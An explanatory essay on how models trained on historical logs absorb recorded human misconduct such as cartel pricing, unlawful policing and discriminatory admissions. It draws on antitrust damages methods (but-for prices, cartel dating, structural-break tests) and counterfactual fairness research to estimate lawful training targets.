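# Keeping models from learning misconduct recorded in historical behavioural data

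## How a model picks up misconduct from past records

A model trained on records of past behaviour learns to reproduce that behaviour. If some of the people or firms in the records were breaking the law or other rules, the model learns their misconduct too, because ordinary training does not separate it from the rest. One response is to delete the records of misconduct. Another is to estimate what the same people or firms would have done in the same circumstances if they had followed the rules, and to train the model on that estimate. Economists have well-tried methods for this kind of estimate, which they use to calculate the damages that price-fixing cartels owe their customers. No published work appears to have applied those methods to training data, so the link between the two fields is an inference, although each field has established results.

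### Learning from a fixed log

A log is a fixed record of situations, the actions somebody took in them and, often, the results. A seller's log might list each week's cost, price and profit. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. A sales manager's pricing habits are a policy, and so is a trained model. The target is the action or value that a model learns to produce for a given input. In most logs, it is the action the person took. A record is tainted if misconduct shaped its action, its inputs or its result. A regime is a period, or a group of actors, under one mode of conduct, lawful or unlawful.

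Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce the actions in a log. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as ordinary supervised learning, with the situation as the input and the recorded action as the correct output. Where actions are numbers, such as prices, a common measure of error is the squared distance between the model's action and the recorded one, which is how *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it. The policy that minimises this error outputs the average of the actions recorded for each situation.

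Offline reinforcement learning uses a log in which each action comes with a reward, a number such as profit. The learner looks for the policy with the highest return, which is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. It must do this from the log alone, without trying any actions. In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) point to recommendation systems and health care as fields where this matters, because organisations there can deploy a new policy only rarely and after long testing.

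### Three routes for misconduct

A model can learn misconduct from the recorded actions, from a penalty that keeps its policy close to the logged behaviour, or from the reward.

A model trained to copy recorded actions has no information on whether an action was lawful. Where lawful and unlawful actions occur in similar situations, it learns their average or their relative frequency. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 *British Medical Journal* editorial by Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes an early case at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. A member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote a program to do the first screening of applicants. He analysed how the selection panel made its choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The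 application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth instead. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act, found the school guilty of discrimination.

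Franglen worked out the rules himself, so this was not machine learning in today's sense. But he judged the program by how closely it agreed with past decisions, as is done with models trained by behaviour cloning, so reproducing the selectors' discrimination counted as accuracy. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program had only reproduced the selectors' existing prejudice and had added none. The school had also hoped that the program would remove inconsistencies between selectors, and if it did, it applied their prejudices more evenly than they had.

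Offline reinforcement learning might seem to escape the problem, since it does not aim to copy. It has a difficulty of its own, however, with actions that are rare in the log. The learner estimates a value for each action in each situation, and where examples are few the estimate is an extrapolation. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate will tend to choose the overestimated ones. The estimate for each step also feeds into the estimate for the step before it, so that errors spread, as *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from logged behaviour. The learner then maximises

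J(π) − α · D(π, β)

where π is the learned policy, J(π) its expected return, β the logged policy, D a measure of the distance between the two, and α a weight that the designer chooses. Wu and colleagues built a general framework around this idea, and *Expressive Value Learning for Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still gives the objective in essentially this form.

Wu and colleagues define β as the frequency of each action in each situation across the whole dataset, however many different people or programs produced it. A log that spans clean and unlawful periods therefore has a single logged policy, a blend of the two, and the penalty rewards closeness to the blend. The effect is easiest to see when D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The best policy then takes a simple form, which *Value-Guidance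 MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out:

π(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/α)

The probability of action a in situation s is proportional to its share of the log, multiplied by a factor that grows with its estimated value Q. If 90% of the actions recorded in some situation were unlawful, the reward correctly scores the lawful action one point higher, and α is 1, the odds in favour of the unlawful action fall from 9:1 to about 3.3:1, and the policy still chooses it 77% of the time. Lowering α to 0.25 reduces that share to 14%. An action that never occurs in the log has a probability of zero at every value of α, so if nobody in the log behaved lawfully in that situation, no reward, however large, will make the learned policy do so.

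The penalty can still be useful, and offline learning can do more than clone the logged behaviour. Wu and colleagues tested the penalty on four simulated robots, using logs of a million steps each from half-trained controllers with added noise. On most of the logs, the learned policy did much better than the half-trained controller. But the reward in those tests measured what the researchers wanted. *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says the penalty's main limitation is its reliance on data from an expert or near-optimal policy, where "optimal" means high in reward. A cartel's pricing may be close to optimal for profit, so a designer who checks the log for high reward would find nothing wrong with it.

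Some rewards are high only because of misconduct, and a learner that trusts them will favour whatever actions came before them. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes a survey in which more than a hundred retired senior officers of the New York Police Department said that pressure for yearly falls in crime had led some supervisors and precinct commanders to manipulate crime statistics. Some commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. A learner rewarded for a fall in recorded serious crime would credit those precincts' patrol patterns with a fall they had not caused. Even a learner with unlimited data and no penalty would make this mistake.

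### Police data from periods of unlawful practice

The same article is the best-known attempt to trace unlawful conduct from official findings into the data behind working systems. It covers predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved in it, mostly from historical police data. Richardson and colleagues looked for places in the United States where public documents showed that the development or use of such a system overlapped in time with a government investigation, court-monitored settlement or similar finding of corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. They found thirteen. In nine, data from the unlawful period was available to train or inform the system. In the other four (Baltimore, Ferguson, Maricopa County and Milwaukee), the evidence was unclear.

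The strength of the evidence behind "available" varies widely. It is strongest for Chicago, where the police had used some version of a risk list since 2012. The published list covered 398,684 people, and most of its variables came from arrest records, not convictions. A federal investigation that reviewed police records from 2011 to 2016 found a pattern of unconstitutional force and also found false accounts of events in officers' reports. New Orleans used software from the data-mining firm Palantir from 2012 to 2018, and officials' slides listed police reports and field information cards among its sources. Federal investigators had found unlawful stops, searches and arrests there between 2005 and 2011, and Richardson and colleagues saw no indication that anyone had cleaned the data. The evidence is weak for Suffolk County, New York, one of the nine, where only media reports indicated that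 a system existed and the vendor was unknown.

The study did not measure how much records of unlawful policing changed any prediction. The researchers did not have the training data or the models, and they write that a lack of transparency kept them from evaluating the extent of any bias. They also did not compare the systems' predictions with those of a system trained on lawful policing. The figure of nine out of thirteen is not an estimate of how common the problem is among American police forces, because the sample included only places where investigators had already exposed police misconduct. The study does establish that data from unlawful policing could have reached the predictive systems, and that the law did little to prevent this, because none of the legal agreements the researchers reviewed restricted later use of data from the unlawful period.

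Richardson and colleagues also doubt that anyone can repair such data. They quote P. Jeffrey Brantingham, a researcher in the field, who argues for detecting and correcting the biases in police data instead of rejecting it out of hand. They reply that police departments have little incentive to identify their own bad records, and that removing known cases does not account for crimes that the police ignored or never wrote down. The second objection is harder to answer, but it matters less when the log is complete. If a cartel kept an invoice for every sale, for example, the unlawful actions are on record and only the lawful alternatives are missing.

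Later work has looked at the systems more directly. In 2021 journalists obtained actual predictions from PredPol, one of the main vendors, and The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reported disparities between communities, including between richer and poorer ones. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than 1% of the predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, were correct. In Britain, Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* (2026) reported that officials in Bristol had quietly dropped at least two risk models built by the local police, while the national standards body was examining around 100 AI tools already in use, aiming to spread the ones that work. Elsewhere in Europe, eucrim's *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive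 Policing" Systems* reported that the campaign group Statewatch saw police use of predictive systems growing and called for a ban. A low hit rate or an uneven spread of predictions doesn't show how much of the problem comes from unlawful records. Measuring that would require an estimate of what lawful records would have looked like.

### Cartels and the 100-week example

Damages experts routinely produce estimates of that kind. A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to fix prices or divide up a market. Such agreements are illegal in the United States and the European Union, and customers who overpaid can sue for the difference. Van Dijk and Verboven (2008), in *Quantification of Damages*, define this overcharge as the price actually paid minus the but-for price, which is the price that would have been charged without the agreement. The expert has records of the unlawful prices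 and must estimate what the same firms would lawfully have charged for the same goods under the same cost and demand conditions. The expert can use prices from the same market in periods when the cartel was not operating (the before-after method) or prices from a comparable market with no cartel (the yardstick method). Training a pricing model on lawful behaviour requires the same kind of estimate, but for every tainted record, whereas a court can accept a total.

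In an invented example, a seller's log covers 100 weeks. The lawful price is 10 plus twice the cost, and the seller charges it in weeks 1 to 60. In weeks 61 to 100 the seller belongs to a cartel and charges 4 more than the lawful price. Cost is also higher in those weeks, for reasons unrelated to the cartel.

| Average | Weeks 1–60 (clean) | Weeks 61–100 (cartel) | All 100 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
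| Cost | 5 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Lawful price | 20 | 22 | 20.8 |
| Recorded price | 20 | 26 | 22.4 |
| Excess over lawful price | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

The recorded price rises by 6 between the two periods, but the cartel accounts for only 4 of that, and the increase in cost accounts for the other 2. Van Dijk and Verboven warn that a before-after comparison that leaves out other influences on price can show large damages where prices merely followed market conditions.

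Suppose an analyst who does not know about the cartel fits a model to all 100 weeks, using least squares to predict price from cost. A least-squares line with a constant term always matches the average of the data it fits, so the model's average price over the log is 22.4. The average lawful price for the same weeks is 20.8. The model's prices are therefore 1.6 too high on average, which is the cartel's overcharge of 4 multiplied by the 40% of weeks in which it operated.

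The error varies with cost, which the average does not show. If cost had been 5 in every clean week and 6 in every cartel week, the fitted line would be −10 + 6 × cost, which gives the lawful price at a cost of 5 and the full cartel price at a cost of 6. If cost had instead varied around those averages with a variance of 0.72 in each period, the line would be 6.2 + 3 × cost, which is 1.2 too high at a cost of 5 and 2.2 too high at a cost of 6. In both cases the slope is steeper than the lawful 2, because the cartel operated when costs were high and the fit attributes part of the overcharge to cost. A seller who kept using either model after the cartel ended, with cost still at 6, would overcharge by more than the average of 1.6 every week.

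The other two routes show up in the same log. If the reward falls with the squared distance from the lawful price, and a penalty of equal weight grows with the squared distance from the cloned model's price, the best price is halfway between the two. Prices then still exceed the lawful price by 0.8 on average, even though the reward is correct. If the reward is profit instead, even this partial correction disappears. At a cost of 6, the lawful margin is 16 per unit, while the margin in the cartel weeks is 20. The extra 4 was possible because rivals had agreed to charge high prices too, but a log of one seller's costs, prices and profits contains no sign of that agreement.

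## Deciding what acceptable behaviour to aim for

In the 100-week example, a formula gave the lawful price for every week. Real logs come without such a formula, so before anyone can estimate a lawful price, they have to decide which one a model should learn, and more data cannot settle that choice. The seller would have charged one price if it alone had left the cartel and another if the cartel had never existed. A competitor that never joined might have charged a third, and a regulator might think all three too high.

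### But-for behaviour

Statisticians describe such comparisons with potential outcomes. For each record i, let Yᵢ(1) be the action under misconduct and Yᵢ(0) the action without it, in otherwise the same circumstances. If Mᵢ is 1 for a tainted record and 0 for a clean one, the recorded action is

Yᵢ = Mᵢ · Yᵢ(1) + (1 − Mᵢ) · Yᵢ(0)

Each record shows only one of the two actions. The but-for target is always Yᵢ(0), which is the recorded action in a clean record but must be estimated in a tainted one. For example, in a cartel week with a cost of 6, Y(1) is 26 and Y(0) is 22.

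A cartel changes a seller's price, its rivals' prices, the amount customers buy and sometimes the firms' costs. The but-for world removes the misconduct and all its effects, and keeps everything else. *Quantifying Harm in Actions for Damages* (2011), the European Commission's draft guidance for courts, describes compensation in the same way, as putting injured parties where they would have been "had there been no infringement". The Commission adds that nobody can observe this situation and that the harm has no single true value, only best estimates that rest on assumptions.

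### Two sellers, two lawful prices

Suppose two sellers each have a unit cost of 10, and each sells 100 − 5p + 4r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. A seller that raises its price by 1 sells 5 fewer units, and its rival sells 4 more.

In a cartel, both sellers charge the same price p, so each sells 100 − p units and earns (p − 10)(100 − p). This profit is highest at a price of 55, where its derivative, 110 − 2p, is zero. Each seller then sells 45 units and earns 2,025.

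Now suppose that one seller obeys the law and chooses its price independently. Its profit is (p − 10)(100 − 5p + 4r), and setting the derivative to zero gives

150 − 10p + 4r = 0, so p = 15 + 0.4r

If the rival stays at the cartel price of 55, the seller's best price is 37. If the rival competes too, both follow the same pricing rule, so p equals r and both charge 25. Each then sells 75 units and earns 1,125.

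A seller's price therefore depends on both sellers' conduct. With the seller's own conduct first and its rival's second, Y(1,1) is 55, Y(0,1) is 37 and Y(0,0) is 25. "The price without the misconduct" is undefined until someone decides whose misconduct to remove.

For damages, the price to use is 25, because the wrong is the agreement, and an agreement cannot continue with only one party. A price of 37 also would not last. If one seller charges 37 while its rival charges 55, the demand formula gives the rival −27 units, so the rival sells nothing and has a strong reason to cut its price. Its best reply to 37 is 29.8. If the sellers keep replying to each other, the price falls to 26.9, then 25.8, and settles at 25.

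The right training target depends on the model's inputs. If the rival's recorded price of 55 is an input, the target should be 37, the best independent response to that price. Sellers outside a cartel may raise their prices for the same reason. A straight line through the clean records (both prices at 25) and the corrected cartel records (input 55, target 37) is p = 15 + 0.4r, which is the rule of independent pricing. If the designer instead pairs a target of 25 with an input of 55, the line is flat, and the model learns to charge 25 whatever its rival does. To use a target of 25, the designer would have to change the input to 25 as well. If the rival's price is not an input, 25 is the better target for use after the cartel has ended, because a model trained to charge 37 would then charge 12 more than the competitive price.

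Correcting the prices does not restore missing sales. If the log has one record for each unit sold, it has no record of 30 of the 75 units each seller would have sold under competition. Rubinfeld (2009), in *Antitrust Damages*, notes a similar problem in law, where damages based on the overcharge can under-compensate buyers who would have bought more without the misconduct.

The figure of 25 also depends on the assumption that the sellers compete by setting prices. If each instead decides how much to produce, and prices then adjust until everything sells, the same demand formulas, solved for price, give p = 100 − (5/9)q − (4/9)s, where q is the seller's own output and s its rival's. Each seller's best output is then about 57.9 units and the price about 42.1, so the estimated overcharge falls from 30 to about 13, with the same customers and costs. Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, warns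 courts and experts in its *Guide for Quantifying Harm from Competition Law Infringements* (2023) that the choice of competition model can change the result significantly. It asks experts to explain how they built the but-for world and why they rejected the alternatives. A designer of training targets should do the same, because nobody could reconstruct the choice from the finished model.

### Own conduct, a peer's conduct or an ideal

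The target that changes the least about the actor in the log is what that actor would have done within the law. It keeps the actor's costs, customers and knowledge, which are usually the reason for learning from that actor. But where the actor broke the law, this target is hypothetical, because the log doesn't show what the actor would have done lawfully. It also preserves any bad judgement that was lawful.

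The advantage of aiming for a lawful peer's conduct is that somebody actually behaved that way. But the peer's price reflects its own costs and product, and a designer who treats that price as the goal makes no adjustment for them. Damages experts who use the yardstick method do make one. Rubinfeld's ideal yardstick has the same costs, demand and degree of competition as the tainted market would have had without the wrong, and experts have to adjust for any differences.

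A designer can base the target on a rule or an ideal without reconstructing history. This is the only option when nobody in or near the log behaved acceptably, or when the law permits something the designer does not want. However, most rules exclude some actions without determining which one to take, as when a ban on price fixing leaves open what price to charge. An ideal can determine the price, for example by setting it equal to cost, but in the two-seller example that price is 10, and neither seller would make any profit.

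Damages law measures the overcharge against the but-for price, not that ideal. Measured against 10, the overcharge would be 45 instead of 30, but the extra 15 would exist without any agreement. Van Dijk and Verboven point out that competition in the but-for world may be imperfect, with prices well above cost, and that even in highly competitive markets firms should be able to profit from superior efficiency or innovation. The European Commission likewise accepts that margins in a market with few sellers might have been high without an infringement. Compensation is meant to undo a wrong, and charging a high but lawful price is not a wrong. US law goes beyond compensation by awarding successful plaintiffs three times their damages, but courts apply the multiplier after the expert has measured the harm, so it does not lower the but-for price.

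This reasoning constrains a designer less than it constrains a court. A firm may decide that its pricing model should charge less than the law allows, but it should then call that target a policy choice, because a price of 10 is a poor estimate of what any lawful seller would have done. If the actor's lawful conduct would have been good enough, the but-for target is the better starting point, and the designer can add a rule such as a price ceiling.

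### The same choice in discrimination research

Researchers who study algorithmic discrimination have faced this choice for years. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) argue that a system cannot learn fair decisions from biased data alone. The data come only from the probability distribution that the existing world produces, and a world without the past bias would have produced a different one. Somebody has to define that second distribution, so choosing a new "ground truth" is partly a moral decision. Their argument also applies to cartels, because a designer cannot tell from a log of prices around 55 whether to aim for 25, 37 or 10. A designer who trains on the log to avoid making a moral choice has still chosen the recorded conduct as the target.

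The best-known definition of a fair target comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Let A be a protected attribute such as race, X the person's other recorded features, U the background factors that A does not affect, and Ŷ the prediction. The condition is

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

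for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The arrow stands for setting A to a value inside a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. The calculation has three steps: infer the person's U from the actual record, change A, and work out everything that follows, including changes in X.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone will overcharge members of that race, even though race is not an input. In a linear model, adding race as an input removes the unfairness, because colour and race together carry the same information as aggressiveness. The St George's admissions program also showed that omitting an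 attribute does not remove its effect.

They then tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They believed that race and sex had biased the exam and both sets of grades, so they could not use any recorded feature unadjusted. One model inferred each student's knowledge as a hidden variable. Another removed the part of the earlier grades and exam scores that race and sex predicted, and used the rest. The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all the features and 0.894 without race and sex. It rose to 0.929 for the model that inferred knowledge and 0.918 for the other.

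The higher error in the law-school test does not show whether the fair predictions were better or worse estimates of ability. Kusner and colleagues call it a small sacrifice of accuracy, but they measured it against the recorded first-year grades, which they themselves considered biased. A model with a different target should be further from the record. For example, a model that predicted lawful prices perfectly would miss the recorded price by 4 in every cartel week of the 100-week log.

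Counterfactual fairness also differs from but-for behaviour because it changes the group of the person judged, while a but-for target changes the conduct of whoever is judging. For a woman who applied to St George's, the counterfactual fairness question is how the selectors would have graded her if she had been a man, and the but-for question is how they would have graded her if they had not discriminated. The answers are the same if the selectors only marked women down. If they also marked men up, the grade she would have received as a man also reflects discrimination.

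Legal tests for discrimination compare the complainant with a comparator, a real or imagined person from outside the protected group. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of comparator by what else differs besides the protected attribute. A ceteris paribus ("all else being equal") comparator matches the complainant in everything else relevant. A mutatis mutandis ("with the appropriate adjustments") comparator also differs in whatever the attribute has affected. In the paper's example, a university refuses tenure to Clara, who has published 12 papers. Mike also has 12 papers and was also refused, so a comparison with him defeats her claim. But Clara is a mother, and research has found that parenthood sets back women in academia more than men. If that kept her from publishing six more papers, the right comparator might be Vincent, who has 18 papers and tenure.

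The two-seller example has the same structure. Holding the rival's price at 55 is a ceteris paribus comparison and gives 37, while letting it adjust is mutatis mutandis and gives 25. The examples differ in that the cartel caused the rival's high price, whereas the university did not cause the unequal division of childcare. A but-for target that removed only the university's own wrongs would leave Clara with 12 papers. Crediting her with 18 also corrects for wrongs or disadvantages that came from elsewhere. Alvarez and Ruggieri describe the two comparators as distinct targets and do not say that either is better.

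Plečko and Bareinboim discuss a similar question about graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men had a 14% advantage in admission rates. Part of the difference arose because men and women applied to different departments. A university may not use an applicant's sex directly, but the law may accept the effect of department choice. US law uses the term "business necessity" for factors that correlate with a protected attribute but that a decision-maker may use because they are relevant to the job or business. Two designers with the same data and causal model could therefore choose different targets.

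### Objections to counterfactual targets

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the whole approach. According to Alvarez and Ruggieri, she argues that comparing two people who differ only in skin colour isolates nothing real, because it misses how race shapes everything else in their lives. They accept this as a criticism of ceteris paribus comparators and offer mutatis mutandis ones instead, but they reject her wider suspicion of causal models and complain that she proposes no alternative. Kusner and colleagues answer that "changing race" is shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which people can actually make, as when researchers randomise the names on job applications. These replies are only partly convincing, because someone still has to decide which of the specific changes belong in the comparison. The objection is much weaker for cartels, because a firm could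 have refrained from joining one and still been the same firm.

A more general objection is that nobody can check a counterfactual. Kusner and colleagues concede most of this, noting that infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same data, even when the data include experiments on every variable. They recommend treating such models as provisional and, where several are plausible, looking for predictions that are approximately fair under all of them. A designer could likewise compute the target under both price and quantity competition and see how much the trained model changes. Clean periods allow a partial check, because Y(0) is on record there, but they cannot confirm Y(0) for the cartel weeks.

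Claims about averages are easier to test than claims about individual cases, but they can hide errors that cancel out. Kusner and colleagues reject them as a standard for fairness because the average effect could be zero despite strong discrimination against half the people and in favour of the other half. Training has the same problem. If an estimated overcharge is 10 too high in half the records and 10 too low in the rest, the total is right and a court might accept it, but a model could learn the errors if they follow some pattern in the inputs.

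### Removing the wrong and keeping the skill

American courts require an expert to separate the effect of the alleged wrong from everything else that raised prices. The modern statement of the rule is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend* (2013). Comcast, a cable television company, had bought competitors around Philadelphia and swapped its systems elsewhere for theirs. Its share of subscribers in the region allegedly rose from 23.9% in 1998 to 69.5% in 2007. Subscribers sued on behalf of more than 2 million customers and offered four explanations of how this had raised prices:

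- Comcast withheld local sports programmes from its competitors, which weakened satellite television.
- It discouraged "overbuilders", firms that build a second cable network where one already exists.
- Customers had fewer competing prices to compare.
- Comcast gained bargaining power over the companies that supply programmes.

The trial judge let only the overbuilder theory go forward for the whole group. The subscribers' expert, James McClave, compared the Philadelphia counties with others where Comcast had a smaller share. He estimated that prices would have been 13.1% lower without the alleged misconduct, and put the damages at $875,576,662. But his estimate assumed the absence of all four alleged effects, including the three the judge had not accepted. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the model could not support a group claim because it had to measure only the damages from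 the accepted theory. It reasoned that prices above the competitive level for reasons unrelated to that theory were not "anticompetitive" in any relevant sense.

The dissenting justices, led by Ginsburg and Breyer, thought the model could still measure the damages from deterred competitors. Comcast itself had argued that the other three effects did not affect prices, and if that was right, the whole price difference must have come from deterred competitors. Later appeal courts have read the decision narrowly. According to JD Supra's *2 Years After Comcast, Little Has Changed*, the Sixth Circuit confined it to cases with several theories whose effects are separable. Caves and Singer, who had both been consultants to the plaintiffs, go further in *Life After Comcast*, arguing that splitting damages serves no purpose where they are not separable.

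The counterpart for training data is to remove the effect of the misconduct and leave legitimate skill in place. The dissent quotes an older ruling that distinguishes unlawful monopoly from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Suppose one of the two sellers has a better product and sells 142 − 5p + 4r units, while its rival's demand is unchanged. When they compete, the better seller charges 30 and the rival 27. If a designer used the rival's price as the target for the better seller, this would remove a premium of 3 that the seller had earned lawfully, and the model would learn to underprice a good product.

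One part of the *Comcast* rule should not carry over. The trial judge found the other three theories unsuitable for proof on behalf of the whole group at once, but did not find them false. That distinction matters in a group lawsuit but doesn't affect what a model learns, so a designer who has good evidence of a second wrong in the log should remove its effect too. If two wrongs raised prices only in combination, the designer can remove their joint effect without dividing it between them. Caves and Singer's argument applies here. The designer still has to separate the effects of misconduct from those of skill. If a seller improved its product in the same week that it joined a cartel, nobody can tell from its prices alone how much of the increase to keep.

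## Identifying the tainted records

Estimating lawful behaviour requires records of it, so someone must decide which records in the log are clean and which are tainted, setting Mᵢ to 0 or 1 for each. The evidence may be an official finding, the participants' own documents, or patterns in the data. Analysts can look for such patterns with screens, which are statistics that flag records resembling known misconduct, or with structural-break tests, which look for dates when prices or another series shifted in a way that known causes do not explain.

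Documents are occasionally complete enough to show which records are tainted. Road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino ran a cartel from January 1999 to March 2005 under a written agreement of thirteen articles. It required members to attend weekly meetings, where they shared out all public contracts and all private ones above 20,000 Swiss francs. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) reports that the members colluded on virtually every contract in those years, so an analyst can mark all the tenders from that period as tainted. More often, the best available source is an authority's decision with a start date and an end date, which are set for legal purposes rather than to identify tainted data.

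### Why legal dates differ from the dates of the effects

A competition authority usually dates the start of a cartel from evidence of contact between its members, such as the minutes of a first meeting, and often treats the day of a raid as the end. *Cartel Dating* (Boswijk, Bun and Schinkel, 2016) explains why these dates can differ from the period in which the cartel affected prices. The authority need not prove an effect on prices, because the agreement is illegal in itself. It may leave out months for which its evidence might not survive an appeal. In a settlement, the parties negotiate the period. Firms that confess in return for immunity want a long period, so that it covers everything they did, while other defendants want a short one.

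Prices also respond to collusion with a delay. Members may meet in September to agree an increase for January. They may join one by one, or fall into a price war halfway through. Supply contracts can keep cartel prices in force for years after the last meeting, and former members may keep their prices high because a sudden fall would draw attention to the cartel.

Boswijk and colleagues describe the delay with a price equation:

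pₜ = α₁ + α₂Dₜ + βxₜ + γpₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here pₜ is the price in period t, and Dₜ is an indicator that equals 1 while the cartel is effective and 0 otherwise. The term xₜ stands for costs and other influences on price, pₜ₋₁ is the previous period's price, and εₜ is a random error. The coefficient γ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly prices depend on their own recent past. The but-for price follows the same equation with Dₜ set to 0. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the overcharge Oₜ:

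Oₜ = α₂ + γOₜ₋₁

The overcharge starts at zero and grows until it stops changing, which happens when O = α₂ + γO. The cartel's long-run effect is therefore α₂/(1 − γ).

If α₂ is 1 and γ is 0.75, for example, the overcharge is 1 in the first week, 1.75 in the second and 2.31 in the third, and it approaches 4. When the cartel stops, the overcharge shrinks by a quarter each week, from about 4 to 3, then 2.25, and to about 0.2 after ten weeks. The indicator is 0 in all ten of those weeks, but the records are still tainted for training because their prices contain part of the overcharge.

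### What a wrong date does to the estimate

The 100-week example shows how much the overcharge estimate depends on the date. Suppose cost stays at 5, so the lawful price is always 20 and the cartel price in weeks 61 to 100 is 24. If the seller sells one unit a week, the true total overcharge is 40 × 4 = 160. To estimate it, an analyst takes the average price of the weeks marked clean as the but-for price and subtracts it from the recorded price in each week marked as a cartel week.

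| Cartel dated from | Estimated but-for price | Estimated total overcharge | Average target for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 51 (too early) | 20.00 | 160 | 20.00 |
| Week 61 (correct) | 20.00 | 160 | 20.00 |
| Week 71 (too late) | 20.57 | 103 | 20.57 |

With the late date, ten cartel weeks enter the clean average, which becomes (60 × 20 + 10 × 24)/70 = 20.57. The estimated overcharge falls to 3.43 a week, and the analyst counts it for only 30 weeks. Of the missing 57, 40 comes from the ten uncounted cartel weeks and 17 from the inflated but-for price. With the early date, ten clean weeks enter the cartel period, but they add no overcharge.

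The general rule for this simple case takes three lines. Let O be the true overcharge, a the share of weeks marked clean that were really cartel weeks, b the share of weeks marked as cartel weeks that were really clean, and T the number of weeks in the log. Then:

- the estimated but-for price is too high by a × O;
- the estimated difference between cartel and clean prices is (1 − a − b) × O, which is too small whenever either kind of error occurs;
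- the estimated total is too low by a × O × T.

Only treating tainted weeks as clean, which makes *a* greater than zero, raises the but-for price or lowers the total. In the late-date case, *a* is 10/70, and the formula gives a shortfall of 57.

Boswijk and colleagues prove the corresponding results for large samples and for all four ways of getting the period wrong: start and end dates both too early, both too late, a period too narrow, and a period too wide. The estimated average but-for price is too high in the first three cases and correct in the fourth. The estimated average overcharge is too low in all four.

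The proof for the full equation treats the wrong indicator as the true one plus an error, dₜ = Dₜ + vₜ. Substituting this into the price equation adds −α₂vₜ to the random term. Least squares gives correct coefficients only if the random term is unrelated to the inputs, and this one is now related to both the indicator and last period's price, which carries earlier cartel effects. Where the indicator is wrong, prices stay high or low for long stretches that it cannot explain, and the fit attributes them to last period's price. The estimate of γ is therefore too high and the estimate of α₂ too low. This happens even when the marked period is too wide, although the errors then cancel in the average but-for price, but not necessarily in each record. Someone who needs a target for every record can avoid the problem by leaving doubtful weeks out of the fit instead of including them with the indicator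 switched on.

Total damages also depend on the price from which the expert subtracts the but-for price. Wrong cartel dates can inflate the total if the expert uses the cartel price predicted by the fitted equation, but not if the expert uses the recorded price, provided that customers do not buy more when prices rise. Suppose the seller sells 100 units in a clean week and 80 in a cartel week, which makes the true total 12,800. If the expert dates the cartel from week 51, the predicted overcharge is 3.2 for every week from then on, and the total is 13,440. Boswijk and colleagues therefore recommend recorded prices and call the result conservative, since any error favours the defendant. In training, however, an overcharge that is too low means a target price that is too high, so the model still learns part of the misconduct.

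A designer who is unsure about a stretch of records should therefore usually leave it out of the clean set. Boswijk and colleagues similarly advise authorities to specify the widest period the evidence permits when nobody can estimate the effective dates.

Excluding records also causes problems when clean records are scarce or the excluded ones are unusual. Cutting the clean weeks from 60 to 50 makes the estimated average only about 10% less precise, but if those ten weeks were the only clean ones with a cost of 6, any target for a cost of 6 would have to be extrapolated. Excluding records because their prices look high is worse, since it biases the estimate downwards. If the clean price were 19 in half of the 60 weeks and 21 in the other half, excluding ten of the weeks at 21 would lower the average from 20 to 19.8. The reason for excluding a record should therefore be based on something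 other than its price, such as a document or the length of a supply contract.

### Estimating the dates from prices

When documents leave the dates open, an analyst can search for them in the prices. Boswijk and colleagues use a procedure that the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed for finding several breaks at unknown dates:

1. Write the price equation with a constant that may change at m unknown dates. Keep the coefficients on costs and past prices the same throughout.
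2. Set a minimum distance between breaks, such as 10% of the sample, so that a few odd months cannot count as a regime.
3. For every permitted set of m dates, fit the equation by least squares and add up the squared errors.
4. Select the set of dates with the smallest sum.
5. Compare this fit with one that has no breaks, using an F statistic, which measures the improvement in fit. Because the search has already picked the most favourable dates, ordinary critical values are too lenient. Use values calculated for such a search, or simulate series without breaks and repeat the whole search on each (the bootstrap).
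6. Repeat for several values of m, and use the largest statistic to test for an unknown number of breaks.

Including costs prevents a jump in the price of an input from looking like the start of a cartel. Including past prices means that a break marks the date when the cartel began to raise prices or lose control of them, not the date when its effect was complete.

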